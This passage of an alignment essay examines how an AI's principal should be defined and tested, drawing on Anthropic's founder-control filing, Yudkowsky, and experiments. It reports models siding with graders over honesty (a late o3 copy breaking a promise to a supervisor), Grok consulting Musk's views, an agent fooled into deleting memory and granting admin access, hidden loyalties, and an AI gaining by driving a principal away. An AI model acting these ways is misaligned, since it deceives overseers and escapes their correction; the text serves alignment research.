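The founders' control can end too. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, explains that a founder can lose LLC membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Lichtenberg writes that the special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

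A fixed group can shrink quickly. If, for illustration, each of seven founders independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year without being replaced, the chance that fewer than three remained would be about 10% after ten years and 51% after twenty. A group can last much longer if its members have successors. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the founders may name confidential, ranked successors, and Ya Libnan indicates that successors count towards the minimum of three.

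The designers of a fixed principal could borrow two of these rules. They could set a minimum number of members, which would prevent Ana from ending up in sole control by outliving the others. They could also decide in advance what happens if the members disagree. According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes split the same way as the public shareholders' votes.

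The filing also shows that a description such as "the founders" can be ambiguous even when nobody disputes the facts. Ben Mann has been part of Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and the company called him a co-founder as recently as 14 October 2026. Dina found a footnote on page 248 of the filing that describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" but excludes him from the group that controls the vote. A spokesperson still thought it fair to call him one. An AI told to serve "the people who founded Anthropic" could know Mann's whole career and still be unsure whether to count him. Dara raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic settled this by listing seven names and stating that its other references to co-founders in the filing don't include Mann.

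An office can change its policies as well as its members. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a promise not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models, and that the company later dropped the firm promise. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, argued that stopping training would do no good. An AI that served Anthropic's official processes would accept the new policy, while one that served the company's wishes as of 2023 would hold the company to the old policy. Some people would prefer the second AI, but others would consider it dangerous because the company could no longer correct it.

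### The case against serving a few people

Yudkowsky objected to giving an AI's builders special status long before any of these arrangements existed. In his view, programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and the fact that they happen to write the code gives them a duty to be careful but no right to rule.

Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment. Some terrorists who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future are building a superintelligence, and they ask what advice they would give an enemy programmer in the same position. He would ignore advice to serve their cause. The most they could hope to persuade him of is a general rule, such as taking everybody's wishes into account and asking what people would want if they knew more. If they want an enemy to follow that rule, they should follow it too. Yudkowsky says he applies the same test to himself.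 The test would rule out "serve the people who built this system", because no team would want a rival to adopt that rule.

He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over how the AI starts out. Fixing the principal at t0 stops people from taking over the system afterward, but it makes this problem worse. If the builders at t0 stay in charge for good and anyone who joins a day later gets nothing, rivals have a strong reason to join the team or take over the project before training ends.

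Yudkowsky questions whether the past should have a veto over the future, as does Tom McCabe, who gave the example of somebody born in 1800. Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. This objection is strongest against an AI that serves the wishes its builders had at t0. Living builders can learn, but three people are less likely than a committee that takes in new members to keep up with everyone else's moral progress.

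These arguments are strongest for the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, one powerful enough to shape humanity's whole future. If a system only manages software releases for a small company, it isn't obviously unfair for it to serve the people who built it. Yudkowsky also accepts that programmers can't avoid having a large influence, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". His design also gives them a temporary role. If a young AI finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending and suspend itself, shut down or call a programmer, which means it would still need to be able to find one.

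*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more immediate danger. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed help from many soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems loyal to a few people at the top do that work, nobody is left to refuse. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, which somebody builds into a system that appears to serve everyone. It recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and check them for hidden loyalties.

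If Ana, Ben and Chen told nobody about their fixed reference and then sold the system to a government, they would have created a secret loyalty of this kind. The designers can avoid that by stating publicly whom the system serves. They can also limit what it will do for anyone, including its principal. But the warning about loyalty to people at the top applies to offices too, since presidents and chief executives hold offices.

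### When somebody captures the office

An office can still be taken over in the way that fixing the principal was meant to prevent. If the iron enthusiasts gain control of the company's board, they can appoint three of their own to the committee, and the system will start pursuing iron, though every step may be lawful. Anthropic's instruction to become passive covers theft, unauthorised training and extreme misconduct, but a new majority that follows the rules but has bad judgement might not trigger it.

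The designers also have to define which decisions are official. If the system accepts whatever the people now in charge call official, anyone who takes control of the company can approve themselves. The definition has to come from a source those people don't control, such as the company's rules as they stood at t0.

That suggests fixing a procedure. The system would store the rules in force at t0, including the rules for amending them, and would accept a new committee only if a chain of valid appointments and amendments led back to those rules. Erin would have such a chain if the board appointed her properly, but a thief with Ben's password would not, nor would an employee who retrained the system at night. The reference is still rigid, but it is to a set of rules rather than three people, so deaths and resignations do little harm.

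A system can't apply this test without seeing the rules, which may not be available. loops points out that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust isn't public. The company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood in early October, gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any mechanism for dismantling it would have to be in that agreement. An AI with only the public documents couldn't tell a proper dissolution of the trust from an improper one. The rules will also need interpretation, which gives a clever lawyer, or the AI itself, some leeway.

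Unlike fixing a procedure, fixing the people protects against a patient buyer who lawfully acquires control of the company, since the purchase doesn't change who built the system. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the designers consider a lawful takeover or the death of the named people more likely. A small team with an outside investor might reasonably fear a takeover more, but if the system has to run for fifty years, the deaths are certain.

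### Successors and delegates

A mixed rule might combine the strengths of both approaches. The simplest one keeps the list from t0 but lets each builder name a successor. However, who the principal is then depends on later events, which the AI may be able to influence.

Suppose the system scores itself from 0 to 10 on how well it satisfies its principals on average. It can reach 7 with Ana and 7 with Chen, but only 4 with Ben, who is hard to please. It could reach 7 with Dara and 10 with Erin, who asks for very little. The table shows the best score it could reach by changing who its principals are, leaving aside any influence on what they want.

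| Rule | How the system gets its best score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The three builders remain principals for life, and their wishes count even after they leave or die | It has nothing to gain from a change | 6 |
| A builder who leaves the company drops out, and nobody takes the place | It gets Ben to leave | 7 |
| A list from t0 names Dara as Ben's successor and Erin as the reserve | It gets Ben to leave and puts Dara off the job | 8 |
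| Ben names his successor when he leaves | It gets Ben to leave and recommends Erin | 8 |
| The board fills all three seats | It gets three people like Erin appointed | 10 |

The second rule limits the candidates to those listed at t0, but it still rewards the system for driving Ben away. The system can influence when Ben leaves and whether Dara accepts. Keeping the list secret, as Anthropic's founders may do with theirs, would make the system's task harder without removing its motive. If the system thought Dara and Erin were equally likely to come next, it would expect a score of 7.5 after Ben left, which is still better than 6.

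The designers could cancel the gain by adjusting the system's score whenever the principal changes, so that its expected score is the same as if Ben had stayed. If Dara's arrival would raise the score from 6 to 7, they would subtract 1. Alignment researchers have studied this idea, known as utility indifference, mainly as a way to stop an AI from interfering with its off switch. It would remove the system's reason to get rid of Ben. But the system would also have no reason to protect his place, so it would lose nothing by keeping quiet if Erin's friends were forcing him out. The designers would also need a reliable estimate of what would have happened had he stayed.

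Yudkowsky's own proposal contains a succession rule on a much larger scale. The AI would start from a group fixed at a date, the billions of people alive today, and their joint extrapolated wishes would determine whether anyone else, such as chimpanzees, is added. If the AI extrapolates honestly, it can't gain by lobbying for new members it would find easy to please, because the decision depends on what people would want on reflection, not on what somebody has talked them into.

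Another reason he prefers to start with a group is that it keeps more options open. A joint decision could later give every person their own wish, but an AI that began with individual wishes could never switch to a joint decision. By the same reasoning, the designers should hesitate to tie a system to wishes from t0, because nobody could release it from them. By contrast, living builders can always hand their authority to a committee.

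The builders, Ana, Ben and Chen, can put a committee in charge of the system's daily work without any succession rule. If the system does what they come to want, and they want it to take daily orders from a committee, it will do so. Erin can join the committee and Ben can resign from it without anyone changing the fixed reference to the builders. If the iron enthusiasts then capture the committee, the builders can withdraw its authority. This seems the best arrangement while the builders are alive, well and in touch with one another. It still leaves the system with a reason to influence what they want, and after the last of them dies, nobody can withdraw the committee's authority.

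Max Harms makes this kind of deference the AI's entire purpose in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024). A corrigible AI lets people correct it, and the one Harms proposes has no goal except to keep a designated principal informed and able to change it or shut it down. PreDCA's AI, by contrast, doesn't defer to its users once it has worked out what they want. Harms's AI should handle a change of mind well, since it has no view of its own about what Ana ought to want. If the builders told it to serve a committee from now on, it would presumably make sure they understood the consequences and then comply.

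Corrigibility is always towards somebody, so the designers still have to decide who the principal is. If a corrigible AI mistook Erin for the principal, it would help her rebuild it however she liked. If all three builders died without handing over their authority, it would have nobody to defer to and no other goal to pursue. The designers would need to decide before t0 whether it should then shut down or look for a successor.

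## Testing whom a trained model follows

Designers can't write Kaplan's operator into a language model as a line of code. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers who its principal is. The designers can put "the people who had built this system by t0" into a prompt or the training data, but they can't see whether the model has kept a rule for finding those people, a list of names, or a vague deference to whoever is in charge. To find out, they have to change the facts about its builders and watch whose wishes it follows.

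### A test in three conditions

Suppose the designers have trained a model to serve whoever had built it by t0 and, to keep things simple, everyone believes that Ben built it alone. Ben wants dates written as 2026-03-01, Dara wants 1 March 2026 and Erin wants 03/01/26, so the model can please only one of them at a time. The testers make three copies of the model and train each on memos, news stories and records that describe a different situation:

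- No change: Ben built the system and still runs it. Dara and Erin had no part in it.
- Replacement: Ben built the system by t0, but Erin has since taken over and rewritten most of it.
- New records: Erin has taken over here too, and newly found records show that Dara, using Ben's account, did all the work before t0 that people had credited to Ben.

The testers then give each copy a thousand routine tasks that involve dates but don't mention anybody's wishes. They repeat the test with the formats swapped among the three people, to cancel out any tendency the model already had to use one date format.

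The results in this table are invented. Each cell gives the percentages of tasks in which a model used Ben's, Dara's and Erin's formats, in that order.

| What the pattern would show | No change | Replacement | New records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the people who had built it by t0 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 85 / 5 / 10 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
| Attachment to the description, whoever fits it now | 90 / 5 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 85 | 5 / 10 / 85 |
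| Failure of re-location: the goal stays with the old name | 90 / 5 / 5 | 85 / 5 / 10 | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| Failure of re-location: the model no longer finds anyone | 90 / 5 / 5 | 85 / 5 / 10 | 35 / 30 / 35 |

The four models look the same until something changes. Erin's takeover reveals only which model follows the description. The new records are needed to tell which of the other three can find the real builder.

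The testers would also have to ask each model who built it. If a model that still follows Ben answers "Ben", the records haven't changed its belief about who built it, so the test gives no evidence about re-location. If it answers "Dara" and still writes dates Ben's way, its goal is still tied to the old name.

A switch to Erin is ambiguous too, because she is both the new builder and the new boss. The testers could train another copy on documents in which Erin runs the project but has never worked on the code. If the model still follows her, it is probably obeying whoever holds the job of running the project. I expect many current models to do this, since Anthropic and OpenAI train theirs to recognise companies and roles, not named individuals.

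No published experiment appears to have varied who built a model in this way. *Social Priors* (2026) groups the beliefs that researchers have implanted in models into facts about the world, facts about the model's own training and graders, and the behaviour of AI systems. It adds beliefs about users, but its list doesn't include the identity of the builders.

### Setting a model's authorities against each other

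The closest design is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models follow their developers and users or their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during reinforcement learning (training by reward). As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

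To separate the two, they used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts, all written as if some claim were true. They taught one copy of a model that the grader preferred a certain style of code and the developers preferred the opposite. They taught a second copy the reverse. If f is the style, the measure is

One measure of whether a trained model follows the grader or the developers is the rate of f when the grader wants f and the developers don't, minus the rate of f when the developers want f and the grader doesn't.

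A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the comparison with users in place of developers, and with a fictional EU law as a control.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the researchers needed opposed preferences. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured one way of building lists in code. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted that style. A similar inference could spoil the test with Ben and Erin, because a model might follow Erin on the assumption that Ben approves of her. The documents should therefore make clear that Ben disagrees with her and hasn't handed over his authority.

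To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version.

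They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
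|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its tendency to side with the grader over coding style also grew during training, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. This evidence comes from a single training run, but it points to a problem for anyone hoping to fix a principal. Designers may worry about whether their model serves Ben or Erin when it has come to follow its scoring process instead.

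The experiment changed what authorities such as "OpenAI Leadership" wanted but kept the authorities themselves the same, and no copy learned that somebody else had trained it. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the method might help check for secret loyalties, but said they had barely explored such uses.

### Implanting a belief about the builders

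The test also depends on the model really believing the documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims: stating them in a prompt, editing particular parts of the network, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim. It checked whether a model used the claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembled that of a true statement. On the first check, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven.

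Only the synthetic documents often succeeded on all three counts. Prompted models used a claim but tended to abandon it in an argument. Even the documents worked poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the methods by training a model to absorb whatever facts a marked part of its prompt contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned those facts when someone pushed back over several turns.

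A little-known team would therefore be a sensible choice for the test. A model can easily accept that a small company changed hands last spring. But a famous model's training data will include a lot about who made it, so new records that contradict this may not convince it.

A new belief might also fail to redirect a goal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on training tasks as a harmless way to help developers find weaknesses. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming worse in other ways when it learned to cheat, but they didn't. Likewise, a model might learn that Dara built it and still keep a goal that earlier training had attached to Ben.

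### Models that mistake their maker

Some models are wrong about who made them even before anyone revises the facts. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (26.8%) claimed a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), the models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both studies used probing or adversarial prompts, so such mistakes are probably rarer in ordinary use. One likely cause is training on text written by other companies' models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already reported similar mistakes, including a Google model that claimed to be Baidu's when users asked in Chinese. A model that served "the company that built me" and relied on such mistaken beliefs would have the wrong principal from the start.

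Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, came closest to changing a model's maker on purpose. They used the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, to tell a model that it was another company's model. Then they asked it to match pleasant and unpleasant words with one of two companies. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 98% of its pairings favoured OpenAI over Google. When they told it that it was Gemini, only 10% did. When they told models that they were "Kingo", a fictitious model from a fictitious company called Ramp AI, the models came to prefer Ramp AI.

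A model that stored a rule such as "my maker is good" and applied it afresh in each context would behave this way. But Lehr and colleagues changed which system the model took itself to be without changing the history of who had built it, and they measured liking rather than obedience. The bias did affect some practical judgements. When models rated job candidates and software, their answers favoured the option linked to their assigned identity about 66% of the time, and an instruction to be neutral barely reduced this.

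Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested for favouritism without telling models anything about their identity, by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient toward their own maker, but the study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Because the study did not vary the maker, the favouritism could reflect attachment to a brand, an organisation or its leaders, or just training data that flatters the company. It may also depend on the task. In *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same forecast about AI progress whether or not the post they were shown carried OpenAI's name.

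### Looking up the maker at run time

The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched online for the position of its maker, Elon Musk, on an issue before answering. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on X, and it answered "Israel".

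The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, asked for sources representing all sides and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked for his views when a user wanted its opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok produced a long comparison of the arguments instead. The behaviour also varied between users. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, also found that Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions. When asked about New York's mayoral election, Grok wrote that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision".

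xAI's explanation, on 15 July, matched Willison's guess. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder (2025) had reported two days earlier that xAI was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

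Grok's search went from Grok to xAI, then to xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and then to the posts on his account. If Musk had sold xAI, Grok might have looked up the buyer's opinions instead. If somebody had taken over his account, Grok could have treated the intruder's posts as Musk's. The episode can't show whether Grok was following Musk himself or whoever owned xAI, because Musk was the owner.

xAI also fixed a related problem, in which Grok searched the web for its own surname and picked up an offensive name from a meme. As Willison (2025) recorded, the company told it to trust the identity it already knew over search results. This is a small step from looking up an answer each time towards storing one.

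An AI agent can also mistake an impostor for its owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who adopted the display name of an agent's owner on a chat platform. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its stored memory and handed over administrative access. A single case doesn't give a failure rate, but this one is very close to Erin using Ben's account. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, though this would help only on that platform.

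### Hidden loyalties and larger revisions

Asking a model whom it serves can't replace watching what it does. In an example from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model calculated in its reasoning how a decision would affect an executive's bonus, but emphasised execution risk and near-term returns in its stated justification. Behaviour can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall implanted facts when asked directly and still fail to use them in a task, so a model that keeps following Ben after Erin replaces him may simply not have remembered Erin. Implanting a belief doesn't make it easier to establish what a model believes either, because the model may still be playing a role, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

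Models may also recognise the test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that misbehaving when testers stage a temptation is evidence of bad aims, but resisting the temptation is no evidence of good ones. So a model that stays with Ben in a test might not do so when it thinks nobody is checking.

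The required training also complicates the test, because testers who train a copy on thousands of documents have arguably helped to build that copy after t0.

Ontological crises are the hardest thing to simulate, because testers write their documents in today's vocabulary of people, accounts and companies. They can teach a model that Dara did Ben's work, but not that its concept of a person was mistaken. Højmark and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning could also give models concepts that such documents can't express well.

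Researchers could get closer with a small model in a simulated office. They would first train it on data in which each account belongs to one person and give it a goal about BEN. They would then switch to data in which several people share an account, and check what the goal refers to after the change. This would test what happens when one entry splits into several, but only for a split the researchers had anticipated.
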